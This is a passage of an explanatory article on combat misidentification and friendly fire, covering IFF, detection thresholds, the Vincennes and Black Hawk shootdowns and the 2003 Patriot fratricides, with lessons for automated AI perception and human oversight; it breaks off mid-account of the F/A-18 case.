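# Lessons from combat misidentification for AI perception in high-stakes settings

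## What is combat misidentification, and how common is it?

Combat identification means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, in time to act on it. The object may be a blip on a radar screen or a warm smudge in a tank's thermal sight, and there may be hours or only a few seconds to decide. Misidentification means putting the object in the wrong class, whether a person or a machine does it. Fratricide, or friendly fire, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

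Official definitions of combat identification have varied. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence* (2002), a British audit of the subject, described it as telling friend from foe. A year later, a defence minister told Parliament that it meant distinguishing friends, foes and neutrals (Hansard, 2003). The third class matters because an airliner is neither friend nor foe, and anyone using only two classes would have to label it as one or the other.

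Military forces have long mistaken friends for enemies, and they still do. At dusk on a foggy day in November 1758, two detachments of British troops, one of them under Colonel George Washington, took each other for the French near Loyalhanna, Pennsylvania, and killed between 13 and 40 men, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study that the US Congress's technology advisers wrote after the 1991 Gulf War. In March 2026 Kuwait shot down three American F-15 fighters by mistake, without loss of life. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the episode to the dispute over weapons that select targets without human input. Software that recognises objects in images or radar data performs the same task of identification, and it can make the same kinds of mistakes.

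### Friendly fire has other causes too

On 25 July 1944, American heavy bombers preparing the way for the breakout from Normandy dropped part of their load on American infantry near Saint-Lô. The official count was 111 dead and 490 wounded. The crews had aimed badly; nobody had mistaken the infantry for Germans. One lead aircraft had a broken bombsight, another bombardier steered by the wrong landmarks, and later crews aimed at the dust from the first bombs, which the wind blew back over the American lines. Artillery is prone to a similar error, in which an observer correctly reports the target's position relative to himself but is wrong about his own position.

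In May 1941, British torpedo aircrews hunting the German battleship Bismarck attacked HMS Sheffield purely because they misidentified it. The Sheffield, a British cruiser that looked nothing like the Bismarck, dodged the torpedoes.

Most incidents involve several errors. A lost gunner may point his gun the wrong way, but he still has to misidentify what he sees before he fires. Analysts must decide which errors to count, so their totals differ. The US Army assigned a single cause to each of 58 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, and attributed 26% to misidentification and 45% to poor coordination. *Friendly fire, historical analysis, and why database size counts* (Syms, 2008) used a British catalogue of about 2,600 incidents and allowed each incident several causes. It found a failure to identify the target in 40% of known events and command errors in 37%. Gadsden and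 Outteridge (2006) describe a more detailed analysis of ten incidents, which found 200 contributing factors, including 25 misidentifications, 42 communication failures and only 5 equipment faults.

These shares don't measure how many lives better identification would save, because preventing either of two errors prevents an accident that requires both. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a computer simulation of land combat in which fratricide disappeared when every unit knew exactly where the others were, and also when every unit had a perfect identification device.

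### From detection to the decision to fire

An attack begins with detection of an object, such as a blob in a thermal sight. Classification comes next, usually in steps: whether the object is a vehicle or a warm rock, whether the vehicle has wheels or tracks, and whether a tracked vehicle is a tank or a troop carrier. Identification means determining which side the object belongs to. This can be the hardest step, since a gunner may be sure he is looking at a truck but have no idea which army is driving it. Then someone decides whether to fire. Even a confirmed enemy may be out of range, or less urgent than another one close by.

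In air defence, computers handle much of this sequence using tracks. A track is a sensor system's record of one moving object, with a number, position, speed and identity label. Operators often work from the label without ever seeing the object.

### Asking the target, and observing it

Cooperative identification relies on the target's help. Units can report their own positions for others to plot on a map, or a target can answer a radio query, as in IFF (identification friend or foe). Engineers developed IFF around the time of the Second World War because radar had begun to detect aircraft too far away to identify by sight.

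The Mark XII was the standard American system when the Office of Technology Assessment described it. An interrogator sends a pair of radio pulses at 1.03 gigahertz, and the gap between them (3, 5 or 8 microseconds in the basic military modes) identifies the type of query. A transponder in the aircraft replies at 1.09 gigahertz with two framing pulses. Between these are twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 different replies. The interrogator's antenna points the same way as the radar beam, so the operator can match the reply to a particular blip.

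An enemy could abuse this simple exchange by sending the question to make aircraft reveal their positions, or by imitating the reply to pass as a friend. The Mark XII therefore also has an encrypted mode, in which the question contains up to 32 coded pulses and the transponder ignores any question without a valid code. But encryption introduces a new kind of failure, because a friendly aircraft with an out-of-date key will not reply.

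A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because there are many innocent reasons for it. Neutral aircraft do not carry the military keys, and in 1993 few American allies used the Mark XII. Jamming can block the exchange. Several pilots said that they had switched their sets off over Vietnam for fear that the replies would give them away. Sets can also fail. Gadsden and Outteridge recount that an undetected IFF fault was one of the causes when an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003. If every hostile aircraft is silent and half of all the others are too, then by Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability on new evidence), silence only doubles the odds that an aircraft is hostile.

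A cooperative system sorts targets into friends and unknowns. Finding the enemies among the unknowns requires non-cooperative identification, which uses features the target cannot hide. Shape and speed are the obvious ones. Its radar and radios also transmit at characteristic frequencies, and the spinning blades of a jet engine shift the frequency of a radar echo in a way that depends on the engine. The flight path helps too, since few people would dispute that an aircraft tracked by radar all the way from an enemy runway is an enemy.

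Each clue can mislead. Radar may lose an aircraft behind a mountain and pick up a different one on the far side. An engine signature identifies only the engine, and the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport can use the same one. In the 1991 Gulf War, Syria was an ally but had the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew the same French aircraft as France. Armies also work hard to disguise their forces.

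### Four outcomes and a threshold

Reduce the labels to two for a moment, hostile and not hostile, and every decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Labelled hostile | Labelled friendly or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| **Really hostile** | Hit | Miss |
| **Really friendly or neutral** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A hostile object that nobody detects counts as a miss too.

In a made-up example, 100 aircraft pass a radar in one day, and 10 of them are hostile. A computer gives each one a threat score from 0 to 100, and the operators choose the score at which the label becomes "hostile".

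| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 88 |
| 60 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 81 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 27 | 63 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 40 catches the last four attackers but puts 25 more harmless aircraft in danger. The computer is no better or worse at telling hostile aircraft from harmless ones. To reduce both errors at once, the operators would need better evidence, which would move the scores of the two groups further apart.

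The base rate is the share of all objects encountered that are hostile, which is 10% in this example. Precision is the share of objects labelled hostile that really are hostile. It is 6 out of 8, or 75%, at the strictest setting and 10 out of 37, or 27%, at the loosest.

In war, the threshold is largely set by the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire. Fighters defending an aircraft carrier treat an approaching aircraft as hostile until shown otherwise, because one attacker that gets through can cripple the ship. Fighters defending a wide area with several layers of defence behind them can assume an aircraft is not hostile until shown otherwise. Dean and Handley (2006), in *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification*, sketch the effect of the rules as two crossing curves. As the rules tighten, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise,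 and total losses are lowest somewhere between the loosest and tightest rules. They warn that the real curves are less tidy, partly because a crew's actions under threat depend on more than the rules.

Misses are also harder to find in the records. Some critics alleged that over-strict identification rules in 1991 had let an Iraqi fighter escape, and that it then shot down an American jet. The Pentagon thought at the time that a ground-launched missile was the more likely cause. According to Dean and Handley, fratricide and harm to civilians are the only effects of failed identification that have been routinely monitored. The historical evidence is therefore mostly about false alarms, and a threshold based on that evidence alone would be too high.

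### Where the person sits

When a machine does the labelling, a person may still control the weapon in one of two basic ways. Under in-the-loop control, the system acts only if a person approves, while under on-the-loop control, it acts unless a person stops it. If that person is distracted, confused or too slow, the weapon still fires under on-the-loop control but not under in-the-loop control.

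Neither arrangement eliminates automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. An operator who approves every recommendation is formally in the loop but adds very little oversight.

### How common is it?

In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24%. It also wounded 72 of the 467 who were injured, so some accounts give 17%, the share of killed and wounded combined. The 24% came as a shock because the military literature had long repeated a figure of about 2%.

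The old figure was almost certainly too low. The Office of Technology Assessment found much higher shares where doctors had examined casualties one by one, and Steinweg's *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* found a consistent 10 to 15%, based on medical evidence on most of the century's conflicts. The table gives the share of deaths in several samples. The 2003 figures exclude accidents, a death from natural causes and one unconfirmed case, to make them more comparable with those for 1991.

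| Sample | Deaths | From friendly fire | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 99 | 13 | 13% | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 392 | 60 | 15% | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Vietnam autopsies, 1967–68 (four weapon types only) | 500 | 51 | 10% | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Gulf War, US forces, 1991 | 148 | 35 | 24% | Office of Technology Assessment |
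| Iraq, US forces, 2003 | 109 | 19 | 17% | Gadsden and Outteridge |
| Iraq, UK forces, 2003 | 14 | 6 | 43% | Gadsden and Outteridge |

The Vietnam row gives a minimum, because it counts only wounds from weapons that were almost certainly in American or allied hands, such as the M16 rifle.

Under-reporting is the main reason to distrust the low figures. American casualty forms had no entry for fratricide, and clerks in Vietnam filed such deaths under headings like "misadventure". Syms notes that war diaries avoid speculation about causes, and careers can depend on the answer. Often nobody knew who had fired. After a night battle off Guadalcanal, the crew of the cruiser Atlanta found nineteen hits from shells with green dye, the colour used by the American cruiser San Francisco. The uranium in American tank rounds also left identifiable traces in 1991, so better detection explains part of the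 apparent rise in fratricide in that war.

The high figures have a different weakness. When the enemy kills very few people, even a handful of mistakes can account for a large percentage of the deaths. Nearly 80% of British combat losses in 1991 came from friendly fire, and one attack by American A-10 aircraft killed nine soldiers. In the 2003 fighting, friendly fire killed six British personnel. That is 43% of British deaths if accidents and certain other cases are excluded, but 18% of all 33 British deaths.

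Syms tried to get round this by dividing incidents by "unit-days", where a unit-day is one battalion-sized unit in the field for one day. British forces had 0.08 incidents per unit-day in the Falklands in 1982, 0.23 in Kuwait in 1991 and 0.07 in Iraq in 2003, compared with roughly 0.1 for a sample from Normandy in 1944. Syms calls the rates broadly similar, but the 1991 rate was about three times those of 1982 and 2003, a difference he attributes to the short, intense fighting. The rates showed no clear decline between 1944 and 2003, despite six decades of new sensors.

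These are all casualty or incident rates, not error rates for identification. Calculating how often a crew mistakes a friend for an enemy requires knowing how many friends it looked at and correctly left alone, which armies do not record in combat. Exercises come closer to providing an error rate. Analysis of British army exercises, which the National Audit Office reported in 2002, suggested that some 12% of ground engagements could involve fratricide. But Gadsden and Outteridge point out that trainers sometimes offer friendly vehicles as targets to test the procedures, so even that figure is skewed.

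## Why did trained crews misread correct information?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. But the ship's radar had tracked the aircraft from shortly after takeoff, and the data tapes show that it was climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF reply throughout.

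Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense released with his superiors' comments as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the tapes with the crew's testimony, minute by minute.

### Seven minutes over the Gulf

Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that could follow several hundred tracks at once. Iranian gunboats had fired towards the ship's helicopter, and Vincennes had pursued them. It had been shooting at the gunboats for about four minutes when the Airbus took off. Then a forward gun jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots so that its other gun could fire at the boats. Books and loose equipment flew across the darkened room where the crew sat at their consoles.

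The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. Bandar Abbas served both military and civilian aircraft, Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday. An operator labeled the new track "unknown, assumed enemy".

The first error concerned IFF. The airliner's transponder was replying in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use. The identification supervisor selected the airliner's track on his console as it left the airfield, but this did not make the interrogator follow it, so for almost 90 seconds he kept interrogating the area around Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, and the ship probably received a reply in Mode II, a military mode, from an aircraft parked at the airfield. The Navy associated the reply's code, 1100, with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a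 possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the captain's large screen. The ship's main computer, which matched replies to tracks automatically, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

A sailor also checked the airline timetable for a matching flight and found none, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

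The next error involved track numbers. Warships that share radar data by radio may at first give one aircraft two track numbers, and their computers then keep only one. Vincennes had first numbered the airliner 4474. The system changed the airliner's number to 4131, which the frigate USS Sides had assigned, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman towards its carrier. According to Cox, Captain Will Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

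When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, the petty officer serving as tactical information coordinator began calling out that it was descending. He repeated this whenever the voice circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting. His own console would have shown the altitude rising. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence passed the reports on without looking at the read-out in front of him. One officer had earlier called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge it, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

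Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off until the aircraft was 10 miles away, less than four minutes after he first heard of a threat. The ship had sent ten radio warnings, seven of them on a military frequency, and he took the lack of an answer as a sign of hostility. Fogarty thought the pilot, busy with the climb and with air traffic control, was probably not listening to the distress channel. The warnings were also too vague for a pilot to know which aircraft they were meant for.

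### The view from USS Sides

Sides was about 18 miles away and had the same aircraft on its radar. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, had heard Vincennes report an F-14. He had his crew point a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft, because a fighter carries a receiver that detects this and its pilot would probably react. The aircraft did not react, gave off no fighter radar signals and kept climbing, so Carlson took it for an airliner. Cox writes that he did not pass this on because he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture than his own. Experiments described in a later section measure this kind of deference to a superior machine.

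Vincennes ran the same test with its own guidance radar. One of its officers remembered that the aircraft then seemed to veer towards another American ship, but the aircraft's recorded course stayed within about a degree.

The comparison probably makes Sides look better than it should. According to the U.S. Department of Defense record, Carlson judged the contact to be no threat partly because its path would not bring it close to his ship and partly because an F-14 had limited ability to harm a ship. Both reasons would have applied even if the aircraft had been an F-14. Sides was also not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. One sailor on Sides did use the civilian code and altitude to identify the aircraft as a "Haj flight", the crews' nickname for the regular Iranian service. A shipmate said the two of them reported this to the officer running the ship's weapons,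 but that officer did not remember hearing it.

### Did the crew see what they expected?

The reported descent puzzled the investigators, so Fogarty asked two Navy medical specialists for help. They attributed it to "scenario fulfilment", which means fitting new data to a story one already believes. The coordinator was certain that an F-14 was flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings. He would have expected an attacking F-14 to dive, so he perceived a dive. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role".

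Scenario fulfilment is an extreme form of expectancy, the tendency to perceive what one expects to perceive. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (Greitzer and Andrews, 2008) gives the example of a pilot who hears that only the enemy is north of a river and fires too early at the first target he sees there. Greitzer and Andrews add that stress narrows attention to the main task, so people miss peripheral information, and that well-practised skills suffer less under stress.

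By Bayes' rule, a crew that knows F-14s are nearby should need less evidence to conclude that an aircraft is one. But if that expectation also changes how the crew reads the evidence, the crew mistakes its misreading for independent support and counts the same belief twice.

The Vincennes crew may also have based their expectations on a skewed sample. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and 125 of those challenges were to Iranian military aircraft and two to commercial aircraft. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single regional control centre in one week that July. A crew that based its idea of a suspicious contact on those challenges would have been unlikely to think of an airliner.

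Rogers never accepted the psychological explanation for the shootdown. Five people at five consoles remembered the aircraft descending, and he asked the medical team how all five could have seen something that had not happened. The team found a shared misperception among so many experienced people "highly implausible", according to Rogers's memoir, which Roberts (1992) cites in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a comparison of the rival accounts. Five psychologists nevertheless told Congress that predictable failures of judgement under stress had contributed to the shootdown, though they were relying on the written reports and had not examined the crew.

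The main alternative explanation is that a track number was reassigned. Dotterway's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), compared the altitudes, ranges and speeds on the tapes with those that witnesses remembered. It found support for Rogers's view that the crew had confused two aircraft, and concluded that stress mattered less than the inquiry had thought. The thesis drew on interviews with Rogers, who had a personal interest in its conclusion.

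Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft shared the number 4131 at the critical time. That doesn't fully answer the objection that the old number, 4474, had passed from one aircraft to another. His own timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the launch, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the airliner, which was flying at about 380.

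The altitude fits less well, because the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet at that moment and several of the crew remembered 7,800. Fogarty explained one man's memory of that figure as the height of the falling airliner 33 seconds after the missile struck. He also suggested that the coordinator might have called out the range, which really was decreasing, and that listeners mistook it for the altitude.

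The tapes cannot settle the matter, because they did not capture what the captain and his adviser did at their consoles or what anyone said over the ship's internal circuits. The five witnesses' memories are not independent observations either, because the witnesses had been listening to the same man shouting that the aircraft was descending. Some of the crew may well have looked up the wrong aircraft while others believed what they heard. In either case, the read-out for track 4131 would have exposed the mistake.

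### The verdict on Vincennes, and its critics

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, that nobody in the Navy had been negligent, and that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Aegis had worked as designed. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The inquiry recommended no discipline. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, still wanted to censure the air-defence adviser for passing on reports without checking them, but the defence secretary overruled him.

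Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the errors had mattered. Crist thought that the final report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that without the F-14 label, the contact would still have been "assumed hostile" and would still have been heading for the ship without answering. If Crowe was right, an accurate crew might also have shot down the airliner, because the rules put the burden of proof on the aircraft.

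The government's first public account had been badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's early statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the normal air corridor, but it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed. The ship's report after the shooting had repeated the false descent and speed, so the crew's misreading went all the way up the chain of command.

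Other critics objected to what the inquiry left out. The public version did not mention that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters to chase the gunboats. Roberts reports that *Newsweek* alleged a cover-up in 1992 and complained that investigators had not interviewed key witnesses. Cox reports that some officers, including captains of nearby ships who had correctly identified the airliner, believed Rogers's aggressiveness had created the emergency. This is the most serious criticism because Fogarty asked whether Rogers decided reasonably under pressure, but Rogers had created part of that pressure by pursuing the boats.

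### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Since 1991 an international force had kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area to protect the Kurds. Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone each day before any other aircraft entered, but that morning the Black Hawks were already there. The daily flight order gave no times for the helicopters, only the words "as required". The F-15 pilots did not know the helicopters were in the zone, although the crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs others, did.

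An Air Force board investigated the shootdown. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, found the board's work thorough but corrected it on several points.

The F-15 pilots questioned the helicopters electronically using identification friend or foe (IFF) and reported no consistent friendly reply. Mode I, a general identification signal, had one code for inside the zone and another for outside. The Black Hawks were inside the zone but using the outside code. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did this and that nobody had corrected them. The board's president blamed the mismatch for the missing Mode I reply, but GAO disagreed. With the settings the lead pilot described for some of his attempts, his equipment should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code.

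Neither the board nor GAO could find out why the F-15s got no lasting reply in Mode IV, the encrypted mode. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot stated that he had at first received a friendly Mode IV reply. Nine days later he testified that it had lasted only a second and that he had attributed it to a system anomaly. The AWACS was receiving friendly replies from the same helicopters. These began about seven minutes before the shootdown, became more frequent, and then continued without a break for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart.

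The pilots then each made a single pass to try to identify the helicopters by eye. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds and his wingman for two or three, and they were unlikely to see any markings at their speeds and distances. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks on stub wings, and the Soviet-built Hind helicopters that Iraq flew carried weapons in the same place. The lead pilot told GAO that he saw no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour, and that he assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", meaning that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as agreement that they were Hinds.

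Several people could have stopped the attack. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS, but nobody aboard mentioned the Black Hawks. The Airborne Command Element, an officer on the AWACS, had the authority to call off an engagement. Standing orders required pilots to report to him before they engaged an unidentified aircraft, but the F-15 pilots did not. He overheard them and kept quiet because he thought they were still identifying the helicopters and did not expect them to fire so soon. The helicopter crews could not hear any of this because their radios were on another frequency.

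Expectancy explains the lead pilot's mistake fairly well, but it can't explain why so many safeguards failed on the same morning. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an army officer and student of organisations, attributes those failures to "practical drift". Each group gradually departs from the written rules in ways that suit its own work, and the departures seem harmless until the groups have to rely on one another to follow those rules. The Black Hawk crews' habit of keeping the outside code is an example. The operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident, so nobody had much reason to notice such habits.

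### Stress or organisation?

The Vincennes inquiry explained the error largely in psychological terms, but it also recorded many organisational faults. Rogers had rearranged the usual duties so that his best air-defence officer sat beside him as adviser. That officer also had to report by radio to headquarters on both the sea and air battles, which left him less time to check anything. The officer who took over the normal air-defence post had not finished qualifying for it. The coordinator thought him weak and began to lead in his place, and everyone accepted the coordinator's reports. Extra listeners had overloaded the main voice circuit, and the large screens Rogers used could not show altitude.

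Most of Fogarty's remedies addressed faults of this kind. He recommended showing altitude on the large screens, making the IFF interrogator follow the selected track, and training crews with drones that imitated airliners. After the Black Hawk shootdown, commanders added the helicopters' flight times to the daily order, gave them radios that could reach the fighters, and painted white stripes on their rotor blades.

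Fogarty also recommended research on stress in ships with complex command systems. The Navy's main effort was the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which began in 1990. Its researchers put naval teams through simulated encounters with ambiguous aircraft and tested changes in training and equipment. In some experiments, leaders learned to give short, regular summaries of the situation, and team members learned to offer information before being asked. These teams coordinated and performed better under heavy workload. Other researchers built a display that plotted each track's history and listed the evidence for and against a hostile identity. Command teams that used it kept better track of the important contacts.

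Greitzer and Andrews cite a study by James Driskell and two of the programme's researchers, Eduardo Salas and Joan Johnston, which found that people under stress attend less to the team and more to their own tasks. This fits Vincennes, where the adviser did not look at the read-out in front of him. But a simulator cannot reproduce the fear of being killed, and better teamwork in an exercise does not show how many real shootdowns the training would prevent.

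The evidence for the organisational explanation is stronger than the evidence for scenario fulfilment. Duty rosters, equipment designs and standing orders show the organisational faults directly, whereas investigators inferred scenario fulfilment afterwards from differences between the tapes and the testimony, and confusion over track numbers might explain some of those differences. The organisational faults would also have let a false report reach the captain, whatever had caused it. But they cannot explain why someone misreads a number on his own screen, and hindsight may make them look more decisive than they were. An Air Force official counted over 130 separate mistakes in the Black Hawk case, but nobody has examined the thousands of uneventful flights as carefully, and many of the same mistakes may have occurred on those too.

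Time pressure can't fully explain the errors. Rogers had only minutes, but the F-15 pilots had no deadline. The helicopters threatened nobody, and the operation's mission director told GAO that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and come back before the helicopters could have left the zone. The task force commander suspected that the pilots hurried because F-16 pilots had scored the operation's only previous shootdown, and two F-16s were due to enter the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s.

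## Why did an automated missile battery classify friendly jets as missiles?

The crew of USS Vincennes got the airliner's altitude wrong even though the ship's computers had it right. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the error began with Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, which reported enemy missiles that did not exist. Its crews believed the reports. Patriot missiles destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado on 23 March, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

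The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none did any damage. But two of the eleven engagements by American batteries in the war were against friendly jets.

The Army's inquiry is classified. Much of the public account comes from John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and studied both shootdowns at the Army's request. His team read the inquiry's documents, but he had warned against the automatic mode before the war, so he has some reason to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right.

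### A mode from a different kind of war

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van in which two soldiers watch the tracks on their screens. A battalion command post oversees several batteries. The semi-automatic mode is a form of in-the-loop control, and the automatic mode a form of on-the-loop control. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

The operator's job is very different in the two modes, though they are only one step apart on a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the scale. At step five, the computer acts if the operator approves. At step six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto, and the missile launches if the operator does nothing.

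In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls asking an engineer at the main contractor where the automatic mode's logic came from. The engineer said it was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once it had permission to start, the computer ran most of the battle. Accepting a high risk of false alarms made sense because little else flies at that height and a single miss could mean a nuclear explosion.

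Patriot works much lower, in airspace it may share with hundreds of friendly aircraft. Hawley calls its rules "brittle" for this setting, meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. A person can look at an odd track and decide to wait, but a fixed rule only checks whether the track meets the criteria. The automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence the computer's decisions as it made them.

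The Army understood some of this at first. When it fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use the automatic mode. The mode stayed in the software because it was available and might be useful in a large Cold War battle.

During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because the steps needed to intercept Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles were too fast and complicated for a person to control each one. The number of Scuds they hit is disputed, and Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft. But the Army came home confident in Patriot, and automatic mode became a normal way of using it.

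### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, heading straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions, so the crew had good reason to think they were the target.

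The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including the absence of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile in service around the world, and a jet descending towards an airfield met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

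A friendly IFF reply would have prevented the classification, but the Tornado sent none. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started and found it working. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and they were set correctly. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a type of power failure that produced no cockpit warning.

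Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though it may have made little difference, because a transponder without power would not have responded in Mode 1 either.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its battalion only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, and had no data link to show what other units could see. According to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, the leading Tornado's IFF was working. A crew with data from other units might have noticed that the supposed missile was flying behind a friendly jet.

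Patriot's task in Iraq was to defend against ballistic missiles, and it had no general air-defence role. But the rules of engagement let a battery defend itself against an anti-radiation missile, so the crew could fire without asking anyone. The self-defence rule applied once the computer had labelled a target as an anti-radiation missile, and therefore gave no protection if the label was wrong.

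Published accounts disagree about how long the crew had. The RAF board put the decision time at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds, and The Cove gives three minutes from classification to impact. These figures may measure different intervals, but none of the accounts gives the basis for its figure. The difference matters because the board believed that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. A minute might also have been enough for a radio call to the neighbouring battery, but ten seconds would not have been.

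It is also unclear how automatic the launch was. The British summary describes a crew that decided to fire, whereas Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the use of the automatic mode. If the British summary is right, having a person in the loop did not prevent the shootdown. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

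The RAF board found that the Tornado had followed the published procedures for speed and height. The planners who wrote those procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Early reports had partly blamed the jet's crew, and Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a claim that the jet had failed to return through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft.

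The two governments also stressed different causes. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, most of which concerned Patriot.

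The longer list is more useful because some transponders will always fail and a safe system has to tolerate that, even though a working transponder would have saved the Tornado. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT master's thesis, analyses the shootdown with a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, based on the idea that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. The Tornado case comes close to that, since the main parts apart from the transponder worked as intended: the computer applied its criteria, the battery crew obeyed their rules and the pilot flew the published approach.

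### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Ten days later, this precaution contributed to the second shootdown.

Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq. Patriot crews were on high alert because intelligence officers had predicted heavy missile attacks there, possibly with chemical warheads. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which drew on Central Command's summary of its inquiry, one battery identified an incoming ballistic missile and notified the battalion command post, which accepted the track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected what seemed to be the same missile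 and concluded that the battery itself was the target, so each report made the others look more credible.

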